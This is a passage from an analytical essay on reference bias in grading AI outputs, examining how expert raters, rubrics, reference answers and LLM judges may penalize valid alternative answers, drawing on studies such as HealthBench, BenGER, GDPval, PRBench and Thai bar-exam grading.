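None of these studies recorded how the reviewers would have done the work, so they can't directly show that reviewers prefer their own solutions. But if specialists each have a preferred solution and take points off other solutions, they should disagree with each other more in their own field than people without such firm preferences do.

There is some evidence that reviewers with more expertise disagree more with one another. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although the researchers had predicted they would disagree less. Gallo and colleagues also found slightly larger gaps between pairs of reviewers with high expertise, averaging 1.09 points compared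 with 0.95 on the weaker applications. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant change in the spread of scores with evaluators' intellectual distance from the proposal, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderately wider spread among the closest evaluators.

This pattern could arise because experts have different ideal answers or because they notice different flaws. Gallo and colleagues suggest that some reviewers share an opinion but express it with different scores, especially when the scores are low. The Norwegian funders did not assign reviewers at random either, and the 15% is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from particular reviewers whose scores regularly differed from their colleagues' scores. Most of the variation depended on the application or remained unexplained, much as in the German law marks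 and the physicians' judgments of AI responses.

Letting reviewers see one another's scores might reduce the disagreement, but it might also lower the scores of unusual work. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators could revise their scores for research projects after seeing others' scores. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators came from a similar field made no measurable difference. If expert raters of AI outputs respond the same way, one doctor's deduction for an unfamiliar but valid plan could lead colleagues to lower their scores too.

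## What happens when experts score AI outputs

The studies of peer review did not record how the reviewers would have done the work themselves, and most datasets of expert scores for AI outputs don't record this either. To detect reference bias, an investigator needs valid outputs that take different approaches, and either a record of each rater's own answer or two different references. Without these, the scores can show that experts disagree, but not that an output lost points for differing from the rater's answer or the reference.

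### Physicians who check one criterion at a time

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, tests how models respond to health questions. It includes physicians' judgments of whether responses met individual criteria, which researchers can use to check automatic graders. The 34 criteria covered matters such as asking for missing context and referring emergencies. Physicians judged that the response met the criterion 77% of the time.

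Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician and the criterion together left 81.8% of the variation in these judgments unexplained. Their statistical model has no term for the response, so this remainder must include both differences in response quality that the physicians agreed on and disagreement over particular cases.

Their other figures allow a rough split. Two physicians who judged the same response on the same criterion gave different answers about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance was 0.18. So about 61% of the variation came from physicians who differed over the same case, including the 2.4% that reflects general leniency:

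| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| General leniency of the physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Differences between responses that physicians agreed on | about 23% |
| Disagreement over a particular case | about 59% |

More than a quarter of the unexplained 81.8% is therefore not disagreement at all.

Many things could account for the other 59%. HealthBench attributes the disagreement to ambiguous criteria and conversations, and to differences in specialization, risk tolerance and communication style, among other causes. Reference bias could also contribute. A physician who would have sent the patient to a hospital might fail a response that gave sound advice for managing the problem at home.

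Some of the disagreement between physicians must be inconsistency, because a physician who judged the same case again would sometimes give a different answer. Suppose physicians contradicted themselves in 12% of repeated cases. Then 12 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement would be noise, and 10 would reflect stable differences between physicians. Nobody can do this calculation for HealthBench, because no physician judged a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies and repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time, but atypia is unusually hard to diagnose.

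Repeated judgments, like those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would not separate reference bias from other stable differences between raters. A physician who twice fails a response for not recommending a hospital visit may be more cautious than a colleague, read the criterion more strictly, or have had a different plan in mind. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know what each physician would have advised.

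Exactly two physicians graded 94% of cases, so most disagreements are one against one, and the data don't show which physician holds the unusual view.

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether some physicians apply particular criteria more strictly than others. Adding a term for this accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion and left the unexplained remainder unchanged. The term would capture a physician who always wants more questions before any advice, but not one who would have given a particular patient different advice, so the result doesn't count against reference bias.

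Unlike the Norwegian grant reviewers, the physicians showed no sign of disagreeing more within their own specialty. This is a weak test, though, because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases assigned to that physician. Criteria that call for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length measures they tested explained only about 1% of the disagreement. An expert's own idea of a good answer ought to matter most for value judgments, so the small difference is mild evidence against a large effect.

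### Physicians who can see the reference answer

HealthBench's physicians judged single criteria, but in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whole answers and could see a reference answer. The questions came from flashcards that German medical students use, each a statement with one part left blank. Five models answered 3,800 of them, and the physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise.

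The physicians were instructed to treat the reference as guidance and to accept different wording or detail if the medical meaning was the same. Pairs of physicians agreed with an average kappa of 0.61. Every physician saw the reference, so that figure doesn't show how much of the agreement came from it. Like a marking scheme in a law exam, a reference can increase agreement among raters whether or not it makes them fairer.

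The blank on a flashcard also usually has one right answer, so an answer that differs in meaning from the reference is usually wrong. Reference bias is therefore much less of a risk with flashcards than with treatment plans. The flashcards could still be used to test whether raters penalize unfamiliar wording, because on four-fifths of the chosen questions none of the five models had reproduced the reference exactly. Investigators could hide the reference from a randomly chosen half of the physicians and see whether that half accepts more of these answers.

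### German law solutions that resemble the reference

Legal case solutions leave more room for valid alternatives. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 new exam-style cases in German law and chose three solutions to each for human grading: one by a person working unaided, one by another person with AI help, and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing where it came from. The expert who had written the case and its reference solution also graded the solutions, but Nagl and colleagues left these grades out of the agreement figures because that expert knew the intended solution.

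The team measured how many words and phrases each solution shared with the reference, using BLEU and two related measures, ROUGE and METEOR. They then correlated these measures with the average blind grade, and with the gap between that grade and the score from an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini:

| | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind grade, 30 solutions by people with or without AI help | .70 | .67 | .71 |
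| Blind grade, 15 solutions by models | .70 | .68 | .78 |
| Judge's score minus blind grade, all 45 solutions | −.54 | −.44 | −.43 |

Correlations of about .7 could arise if the reviewers rewarded resemblance for its own sake, but sound grading can also produce them, especially on German law exams. A good solution has to cite the right statutes, define their terms in more or less standard language and apply them to the facts in a fixed order, so it will share many phrases with any other good solution. The reviewers also used a rubric based on the reference solution, so they were supposed to reward some of the resemblance. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the correlation weakened but did not disappear.

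The solutions also varied widely in quality. People gave those by Llama 4 an average of 19.9 points and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 76.2, so most of the correlation probably comes from the difference between poor and good solutions. Testing for reference bias requires comparing equally good solutions, where one follows the reference's approach and the other doesn't. BenGER has only one reference per case, and 45 solutions are too few to find many such pairs.

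A measure of similarity in meaning correlated much more weakly with the grades, at .32. This is not enough to conclude that reviewers responded to familiar wording more than to substance. The figure covers only 22 solutions, and such measures mostly detect whether two texts are about the same thing, which all solutions to the same case are.

### Why the judge rewarded overlap less

The negative correlations in the table mean that the LLM judge tended to score solutions lower than the human grade when the solutions shared many words with the reference, and higher when they shared few. Nagl and colleagues conclude that the judge shows the opposite of a bias toward solutions written in the style of the reference.

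That holds relative to the reviewers, but it has several possible explanations. The reviewers may have given too much credit for resemblance, which would make the judge fairer. The judge is prompted to award comparable points to defensible alternative solutions, and it may have done so better than people did. Or both may have given too much credit for resemblance, the judge slightly less.

Another possible explanation is that the judge used a narrower range of scores. Suppose reviewers give a good solution 80 and a bad one 20, while a cautious judge gives them 70 and 40. The good solution will usually share more words with the reference. The judge would then usually score 10 points below the reviewers when overlap is high and 20 points above them when it is low, even if overlap had no effect on its scores. The published averages fit this explanation. People gave Llama 4 an average of 19.9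 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 76.2, while the judge's averages were 37.8 and 68.3. However, the human averages cover only two solutions by each model, while the judge's cover 15. Investigators could test this by rescaling the judge's scores to have the same spread as the human grades and repeating the calculation.

The judge's scores also matched the reviewers' grades less closely on solutions by models, with a correlation with the average blind grade of .64, compared with .76 on solutions by people. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each of the five blind graders, they checked whether the judge's scores fitted the other reviewers' grades about as well as that grader's did, with a small allowance in the judge's favor because a model is cheaper. The judge passed for three of the five on solutions by people and for none on solutions by models,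 although the small samples make both results very uncertain.

Even a judge that passed for all five could have reference bias, because the test uses human grades as the standard. If the reviewers take points off valid alternatives, a judge that does the same will pass more easily.

### What the task author's grade could add

BenGER is most useful here because the person who wrote each task's reference solution also graded the solutions. Much like Doctor A, that person has a definite answer in mind and good reasons for it. If these graders reward closeness to their own solution more than blind reviewers do, their grades should rise relative to the blind grades as overlap with the reference increases.

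Nagl and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their data should allow it. They state that the files published with the paper reproduce every number in the results, which include a test of how closely each blind reviewer and the judge matched the task author's grade on each solution. The files should therefore contain both the reviewers' grades and the task author's.

The published averages allow a very rough comparison between the task authors' grades and the blind grades. In the blind grades, solutions written with AI help scored 13.6 points higher than unaided ones. The gap is 14.7 points when the task authors' grades are included. Because the task authors supplied one grade in four, the gap in their grades alone must have been about 18 points. Across all 220 solutions by people that the team collected, those written with AI help also shared more words with the reference on average,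 so we would expect a larger gap in the task authors' grades if they favored solutions like their own. But a difference of four or five points between the gaps, across 30 solutions, could easily be chance.

Even a clear difference between the task authors' grades and the blind reviewers' grades would need careful interpretation. The task authors were the most expert graders, and they knew which problems they had built into the case, so they may have rewarded solutions for finding those problems. They also did not grade blind, so they may have known which solutions involved AI. The blind reviewers used a reference-based rubric, so they too may have favored answers close to a reference, and that bias would not show up in the comparison. The most informative solutions would be those that reach a different but defensible conclusion, as judged by lawyers who had seen neither grade.

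Reviewers also seem to have disagreed more about solutions written with AI help. The ICC for a single blind reviewer was .46 for these solutions and .71 for unaided ones. An ICC can fall simply because the outputs are more alike, but the individual grades were about equally spread in both groups. If reviewers did disagree more, their own preferences may affect the score more once an answer is competent. The evidence is thin, with 15 solutions in each group, and the ICC for solutions by models was .69, close to the figure for unaided solutions.

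### AI work beside a professional's own

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to write a task from their own job and supply the work they had produced for it. Graders from the same occupation then compared that work with a model's, with neither labeled. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the 2025 paper, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

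In this design, no grader compares a model's work with their own, and removing the labels helps keep graders from favoring work because a human did it. But graders can still favor whichever version is closer to what they would have produced. If most accountants lay out an audit the same way, that layout will appear more often in the accountant's version than in the model's. The graders would then agree that the accountant did better, and readers could not tell from the win rate how much of the advantage came from professional habit.

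The graders agreed 71% of the time, but chance would produce 50% agreement if wins and losses were equally common and nobody declared a tie, so 71% is only a modest improvement. In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. The experts rated the work "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of cases and better than the professional's in 23%. In the other half, roughly, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

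If GDPval's graders penalize valid alternatives, many of the affected outputs should be in that last group. But the group will also contain plenty of work that really was weaker, and the ratings don't distinguish the two. The 23% may be an underestimate, because the experts could see from the rating options that someone had already preferred the human version, and saying otherwise meant disagreeing with that person.

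The graders mostly cited ordinary faults in their written reasons. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, and GPT-5 because of formatting errors. Some of these errors were real, such as black squares in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. When the team told GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points. So reference bias can't account for all of the losses, though a grader who dislikes an unfamiliar approach may also look harder for formatting errors, as Mahoney's reviewers did when they disagreed with the results.

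A better test would require knowing how each grader would have done the task. The 220 public tasks took professionals an average of nearly seven hours each, so asking every grader to complete one first would add many hours of work. Asking graders to outline their approach briefly would take much less time. Each model output in the main comparison had three graders. Investigators could check whether graders whose outlines matched the model's approach preferred its work more often than the other graders of the same output.

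### Standards that experts only partly state

An outline would help only if experts can say what they are looking for. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they often can't fully do so. Nine experts, three in language technology and six in the IT industry, scored AI-generated, patent-based business proposals on criteria such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each score and their reasons in a few examples.

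Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each expert's exact scores. One method altered the model directly, using a description of the expert. When the description gave only the expert's background, the model predicted between 20% and 39% of the scores exactly, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. When the description also included the expert's reasons, accuracy was again lower than with background alone for seven of the nine.

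Adding a few examples of an expert's actual scores to the prompt was more useful. It raised average accuracy from 16% to 27%, with gains for all nine experts. This suggests that experts' scores reflect standards that their own descriptions leave out. It fits the clinical interviews, in which some doctors could point only to a gut feeling.

The evidence has limits. Some of the drops are small enough to come from one or two predictions, and a larger model might make better use of written criteria. Altering a model to absorb a long description may also fail for technical reasons unrelated to the expert. Lin and colleagues note that the experts may have been rationalizing, since they described their criteria after scoring. The team also didn't ask the experts what an ideal proposal would look like, so the study can't show that they penalized proposals for differing from one.

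It does give a reason not to rely on experts' explanations when looking for reference bias. If experts struggle to describe their criteria accurately even when asked, a rater who takes two points off an unfamiliar plan may be unable to say that they did so because it was unfamiliar. For the test with outlines, asking graders what they would do would be safer than asking what they value.

### Agreement with the person who judges

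Researchers have more directly studied a related question, whether people prefer responses that agree with the user's stated opinion. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in human preference data, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. If people favor responses that agree with them, experts might well favor answers that match their own.

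Later evidence makes the preference look weaker and more selective. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested it in three datasets, including one from crowdworkers playing users and one from real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' responses. Preferred responses were only modestly more agreeable, and people often favored agreement where it was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. The results count against a general preference for flattery, which would show most clearly when the user was wrong. However, agreement mattered more in conversations that showed little openness.

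Neither result transfers directly to expert raters. Most people in these datasets were not experts, and an opinion in a prompt differs from an unwritten ideal answer. A user who writes that a certain drug is best gives the model an opinion to agree with. Doctor A's preference for a calcium channel blocker is not in the prompt, so the model's plan may match it only because the drug is a common choice.

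Two studies of experts come closer to answering this question because they compare an AI's recommendation with the expert's own judgment. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists making patient triage decisions trusted an AI's recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own view. This could be sensible if the psychologists were usually right.

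*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) weakens that defense by examining cases in which both the expert and the AI were wrong. Pathology experts made an estimate alone, then another after seeing the AI's advice. When the AI's wrong estimate was close to the expert's own, the expert's final answer was closer to the AI's. This would also happen if experts ignored the advice, since their first estimates were already close to it. A further analysis addressed this problem and found that experts gave more weight to advice that agreed with them. Yaniv found a similar pattern among his more accurate students.

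The pathologists could not know that both estimates were wrong, and agreement between two estimates is normally some evidence that both are right. But the result shows how an expert's own answer can lead them to overrate a bad output as well as underrate a good one. If Doctor A had overlooked the patient's pregnancy and chosen an ACE inhibitor, Doctor A might well have given a high score to a model's plan with the same mistake. That would come from the same habit of judging outputs by one's own answer, but it isn't reference bias as defined here because the plan isn't valid.

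Unlike HealthBench and GDPval, both studies recorded the expert's own judgment on the same case. However, like Yaniv's students, the experts were deciding how much to rely on advice rather than scoring it.

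## How rubrics, answer keys and automatic graders carry one expert's answer forward

An expert who writes a reference answer or a rubric affects the score of every output that people or models later grade with it, while an expert who scores outputs one at a time affects only those outputs. If the reference answer or rubric favors one valid answer over another, graders who follow it will do the same, even if they have no preference themselves.

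### From an ideal answer to a list of criteria

Suppose Doctor A writes down an ideal plan for the patient with high blood pressure. It starts a calcium channel blocker, warns about swollen ankles, schedules another blood pressure check within a month and advises the patient to eat less salt. A developer then turns each element into a yes-or-no criterion with a weight. In *Rubricon* (2026), Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues at the company Handshake AI describe a way to generate rubrics automatically, and they give critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. With those weights, Doctor A's rubric might look like this:

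| Criterion | Weight | Calcium channel blocker plan | ACE inhibitor plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a calcium channel blocker | 5 | met | not met |
| Schedules a blood pressure check within a month | 3 | met | met |
| Advises less salt | 3 | met | met |
| Warns about swollen ankles | 1 | met | not met |

The normalized score is the total weight of the criteria an output meets, divided by the total positive weight:

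score = Σ w_k × v_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and v_k is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also give negative weights to criteria that describe faults. The denominator leaves out these negative weights, so an output that has every desired feature and no faults scores 1.

The calcium channel blocker plan scores 12/12, or 1, and the ACE inhibitor plan scores 6/12, or 0.5. The ACE inhibitor plan includes the kidney and potassium tests that its drug requires, but they add no points because no criterion covers them.

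On a ten-point scale, the ACE inhibitor plan loses five points under the rubric, although Doctor A took off only two when scoring the plan as a whole. A weight of 5 is reasonable for choosing a suitable drug, since a plan without one would be useless. But the criterion names a single drug, so a plan with another suitable drug loses as much as a plan with none. If the criterion were "recommends a standard first-choice drug", the ACE inhibitor plan would score 11/12, losing only the point for the ankle warning.

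Whoever writes the criteria therefore has to recognize which parts of the ideal answer another good answer could do differently. *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of automatically generated rubrics, leaves much of this to a language model. Under one of its prompts, the model gets a question and a reference answer and must write 3 to 25 criteria that penalize outputs for falling short of the reference's quality. It must not copy the reference but must treat it as authoritative, so it has to work out for itself which features make the reference good and which merely reflect its author's preferences.

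### Points for a step that a sound answer never reaches

Sometimes careful wording is not enough. Nagl describes a law rubric with four points for question A and six for step B, where the answer to A determines whether B arises at all. If a candidate argues perfectly for a defensible answer to A that makes B unnecessary, they earn all four points for A but have no reason to write about B, which carries the other six.

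With a fixed total of ten, the candidate gets 4/10, a poor score for a sound answer. If the grader removes B from the total, the candidate gets 4/4. Neither result is clearly fair. With the fixed total, the candidate loses as many points for skipping an unnecessary step as for getting it wrong. Rescaling gives full marks to someone who never had to show the skill that B tests.

Suppose another candidate answers A the other way, also defensibly, and earns four points there and three of the six for B. The resulting 7/10 beats the shorter answer under the fixed total but loses to it under rescaling. The two candidates did equally well on A, the only question both had to answer, so their ranking depends entirely on how the grader calculates the total. Rescaling also gives each remaining point more weight, so losing one point in A lowers the score by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 under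 the fixed total.

Nagl concludes that marking B "not applicable" is not enough, and that the examiner also needs a rule that gives each path comparable opportunities to score. The grader also has to record why B is missing, because leaving it out is a real omission if, for example, the task asked candidates to discuss B regardless.

Many automatic graders can't make that distinction. The one that Tkachenko and colleagues used received a single criterion and the response, without the question, and could answer only yes or no. In one of their examples, a criterion said that if a response mentioned whether the anesthetic lidocaine was an essential medicine, it had to describe that status correctly. The grader failed a response that never mentioned the drug's status. A later step removed the criterion, but the example shows a risk in conditional wording. "If the plan uses an ACE inhibitor, it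 includes kidney tests" is meant to allow either drug, but a grader might fail a plan that uses a calcium channel blocker.

### Criteria that turn an expert's choices into requirements

Tkachenko and colleagues also tried to improve rubrics using a correct answer written by an expert. One language model compared an output with that answer to find flaws, and another turned any flaws the rubric had missed into new criteria. The new criteria tended to fit the expert's answer too closely and made requirements of its details and choices of solution. Tkachenko and colleagues warned that such criteria could penalize valid alternatives simply for being different.

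This directly describes how reference bias gets into a rubric, but the paper reports it as an observation, without saying how often it happened or how many points valid outputs lost. The result is unsurprising because a model that has to find flaws by comparison will find differences, and it needs subject knowledge to recognize that some of them aren't flaws.

The final version of Rubricon doesn't use this step. When an expert's answer is available, the prompt includes it as one example of a good response, with a warning that other good responses should still pass. The published tests don't show how well this warning works, because they mostly measure whether the generated rubrics rank outputs in the same order as expert-written rubrics. If an expert's rubric penalizes a valid alternative, a generated rubric that accepts the alternative will agree with the expert's less and score lower on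 these tests.

Rubricon also removes criteria that weaker models meet clearly more often than stronger ones. That filter would catch some bad criteria but could easily keep one that favors a single valid answer. If four of five responses from a strong model recommend a calcium channel blocker, compared with one of three from a weak model, the criterion "recommends a calcium channel blocker" has pass rates of 80% and 33%. It therefore seems to identify better responses, even if the strong model just tends to choose that drug.

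Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, test each proposed criterion more directly, by checking whether a strong answer can do without it. For the criterion "recommends a calcium channel blocker", the test would work as follows:

1. A language model writes the best plan it can that does not recommend a calcium channel blocker but meets every criterion already in the rubric.
2. The model edits that plan as little as possible so that it does recommend one.
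3. Another model, the comparator, judges which of the two plans is better.

If the original was a good ACE inhibitor plan, the edited plan should be no better, and the method rejects the criterion. Writing the alternative from scratch matters because a model that started with a calcium channel blocker plan and edited it to break the criterion might just delete the drug. That would make the plan worse and the criterion seem necessary. Yang and colleagues run both comparisons and keep a criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both.

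They then used the finished rubrics to predict which of two responses was better on nine sets of test questions. Average accuracy was 79.24% with both comparisons and 76.11% without the strong alternatives. Leaving those out lowered accuracy on eight of the nine sets. But the method's stated aim is to remove unnecessary criteria, such as requiring a response to check a multiple-choice answer in two separate steps. The test questions don't isolate valid answers that take different approaches, so the gain may come mostly from removing such criteria.

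The comparator could also favor calcium channel blockers, as the expert does, and would then approve the criterion. And because each alternative has to meet the criteria already in the rubric, the method could lock in a choice gradually. Suppose an earlier test showed that adding an ankle warning improved a calcium channel blocker plan, and the warning was added to the rubric. Every ACE inhibitor plan would then have to warn about a side effect typical of the other drug. Switching such a plan to a calcium channel blocker would look like an improvement, so the method might accept the drug as a requirement too.

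### What a second expert's approval shows

Another safeguard is to have a second expert check the rubric. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) did this in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks also wrote the rubrics, which contain 19,356 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. For each task, a second expert reviewed and edited the first expert's work. An independent expert then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" for clarity and validity, and the experts agreed on 93.9%.

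This is good evidence that the criteria are clear and mostly accurate. But rubrics average nearly 18 criteria each, so a 6.1% disagreement rate means about one disputed criterion per rubric.

A reviewer can approve a criterion that rejects other valid answers. A doctor may well agree with "recommends a calcium channel blocker" because the drug is a standard first choice. The same doctor might also agree with "recommends an ACE inhibitor", but a plan that starts with one drug can't meet both criteria. To detect reference bias, the reviewer would have to judge whether a good answer could fail the criterion.

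For many criteria, the two questions have the same answer. If a claim expires after one month, every valid memo that discusses the deadline has to say so. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the experts to state the relevant jurisdiction in their questions, partly to make the rubrics less subjective, and doing so legitimately rules out some alternative answers. The 93.9% is therefore more reassuring about factual criteria than about criteria that require a particular strategy.

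Yang and colleagues found that a bad criterion can be hard to spot by reading a rubric. They had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, then asked two other models which version was better. On rubrics from HealthBench, the two models chose correctly 40% and 15% of the time when they compared the rubrics' text, and 91% and 76% of the time when they compared responses written to fit each version. Experts may read criteria more critically than these models did, but the result is a reason to check a rubric by grading answers with it.

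A reviewer could also judge whether each criterion is essential. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, the content validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the criterion essential. The ratio is 0.6 if four of five experts call it essential, and −0.6 if only one does. All five might accept "recommends a calcium channel blocker" as a valid criterion, but few would call it essential.

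Aich and colleagues list nine ways a rubric can fail, including rigidity, where a criterion is so narrow that it penalizes good answers. They had a language model introduce such faults into expert-written rubrics and estimated that making half of the criteria rigid would lower the average ratio by nearly 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. So asking what is essential does detect rigid criteria, at least those a model was told to create. However, the "experts" on the panel were GPT-5.5 playing five specialists, who may share a preference that five people would not.

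Aich and colleagues were also able to compare the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with the same simulated panel's judgments. In 10 of them, criteria that the panel judged less essential tended to carry more weight. The panel may be wrong about some of these rubrics, but the finding fits the earlier evidence that experts give extra importance to their own strengths, an emphasis that a rubric would then apply to every output.

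A better check on PRBench would have the independent experts answer some of the questions before seeing the rubrics, then grade those answers with the rubrics. If a competent expert's answer lost points, other experts could decide whether it had a real fault. Something similar has already happened by accident. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written responses supplied with HealthBench don't score highly under its physician-written rubrics. Those responses may just have been short or incomplete, but the finding shows that a rubric can require much that a person answering the same question left out.

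### Why a reference makes automatic graders more accurate

Even a well-worded rubric may not help if an LLM judge relies mainly on the reference answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested what judges rely on, using open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six model configurations wrote answers, and the same six graded them. On 12 questions, Lin removed parts of the grading material and had the judges grade the same answers again:

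| What the judges received | Agreement among judges (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | .880 |
| Official answer only | .888 |
| Neither | .628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference to agreement. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement sharply and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks, probably because the judges missed more errors. If judges rely this heavily on the official answer, rewriting the criteria to allow alternative answers may have little effect as long as judges can still see one expert's answer.

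That conclusion may not hold for other subjects. Nagl describes GradeLegal, a study of German law exams in which GPT-5 agreed with human graders more closely with a grading scheme than with a sample solution, and most closely with both. The same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less. Criteria may matter more in law because a sample solution doesn't show how much each step is worth.

Lin's figures also measure only how well the judges agreed with each other, because no people graded the answers. If the judges share a bias toward the reference, that can even raise the ICC. Suppose differences in quality give the answers' scores a variance of 1, and disagreement among judges adds 0.5. The ICC is then 1/1.5, or .67. Now suppose every judge takes two points off the same half of the answers, good and bad alike, because those answers differ from the reference. This adds 1 to the variance between answers,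 and the ICC rises to 2/2.5, or .80.

To check the judges' accuracy, Lin also had them grade the official answers, which earned 99% of full marks on average. This shows that the judges recognized the official answer, but not that they would have given full marks to a different valid one.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM judges' verdicts with experts', with and without human reference answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 model responses correct or incorrect. Without a human reference, the LLM judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. When GPT-4o judged pairs of responses to questions it couldn't answer, using its own answer as the reference, its kappa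 with the experts was 0.16. A correct human reference restored much of the lost agreement.

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer:

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

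Judges did much worse with a wrong reference than with none, so they will follow a reference even when it leads them to the wrong verdict. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that the existing benchmark supplied as references for its 40 questions and found that 15 were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning.

The experiment changes the reference and keeps the responses fixed, much like the translation experiments, but the changed references were wrong rather than valid alternatives. The questions were also meant to have one unambiguous answer, so a response that reached a different result from a correct reference was wrong. The experts saw the human-written reference too, which may explain some of their agreement with judges given the same one.

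A reference answer can make a judge more accurate and still lead it to reject valid answers that differ from the reference. A judge that can't work out a lease expense can still check the response's final figure against the reference's, because every valid method gives the same figure. When valid answers reach different results, that check marks some of them wrong, and a judge that can't solve the problem usually can't recognize a valid alternative either.

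Suppose a judge grades 100 outputs, of which 60 are valid and follow the reference's approach, 10 are valid and take another approach, and 30 are invalid. Without a reference, the judge is right about 70% of each group. With one, it accepts everything that follows the reference's approach and rejects everything else:

| | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 70 | 90 |
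| Valid alternatives accepted, out of 10 | 7 | 0 |

The reference raises the judge's accuracy by 20 points, but the judge then fails every valid alternative. A developer who looked only at overall agreement with experts would prefer the judge with the reference. Real judges are less rigid than this one, but few studies would show how rigid they are. Nagl's survey of work up to October 2026 found no automatic grader of legal answers that researchers had tested with defensible alternatives.

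Automatic graders that follow a written standard can also be too generous. Nagl reports a Polish study in which an automatic grader had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three rulings written by models 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The sample is very small, but it shows that an output can earn points on most of the expected criteria and still be unacceptable to experts.

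### A reading of the rules that no judge reproduced

A written standard leaves something for the grader to interpret, and LLM judges may all interpret it the same way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 exam answers, using the same questions, official grading rules and model answers. Nearly all the disagreement among the examiners came from three answers to one question. Each reached the right conclusion but didn't cite a section of the code that the model answer treated as decisive.

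The grading rules allow 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify which range applies when a decisive citation is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The three examiners had written the questions and model answers, so even people who write a model answer can disagree about how many points to deduct for departing from it.

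Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 gave these answers an average of at least 5 points, in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. The remaining judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33, but it gave one of the answers 5.5 and matched the strict examiner poorly on the rest of the exam. No judge reproduced the strict reading of the rules, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider it legitimate.

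This doesn't show that LLM judges penalize valid alternatives. The strict examiner insisted on the model answer's citation, while most of the judges were more lenient even though they could see it. Nagl also points out that the examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answers, not about a different legal path. The minority reading comes from one examiner and three answers, so it may just be unusually harsh.

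The study does show that using many LLM judges isn't like using many experts. The three judges that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied in most detail agreed with one another much more than the examiners did (Krippendorff's alpha of .77 versus .36). Without the three disputed answers, the figures were .79 and .73. The judges were more consistent almost entirely because they shared one reading where the examiners had two. Developers often choose the judge that best matches the average human score, which also selects for the majority's reading, in this case the lenient one.

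### Tests and proofs that allow only one solution

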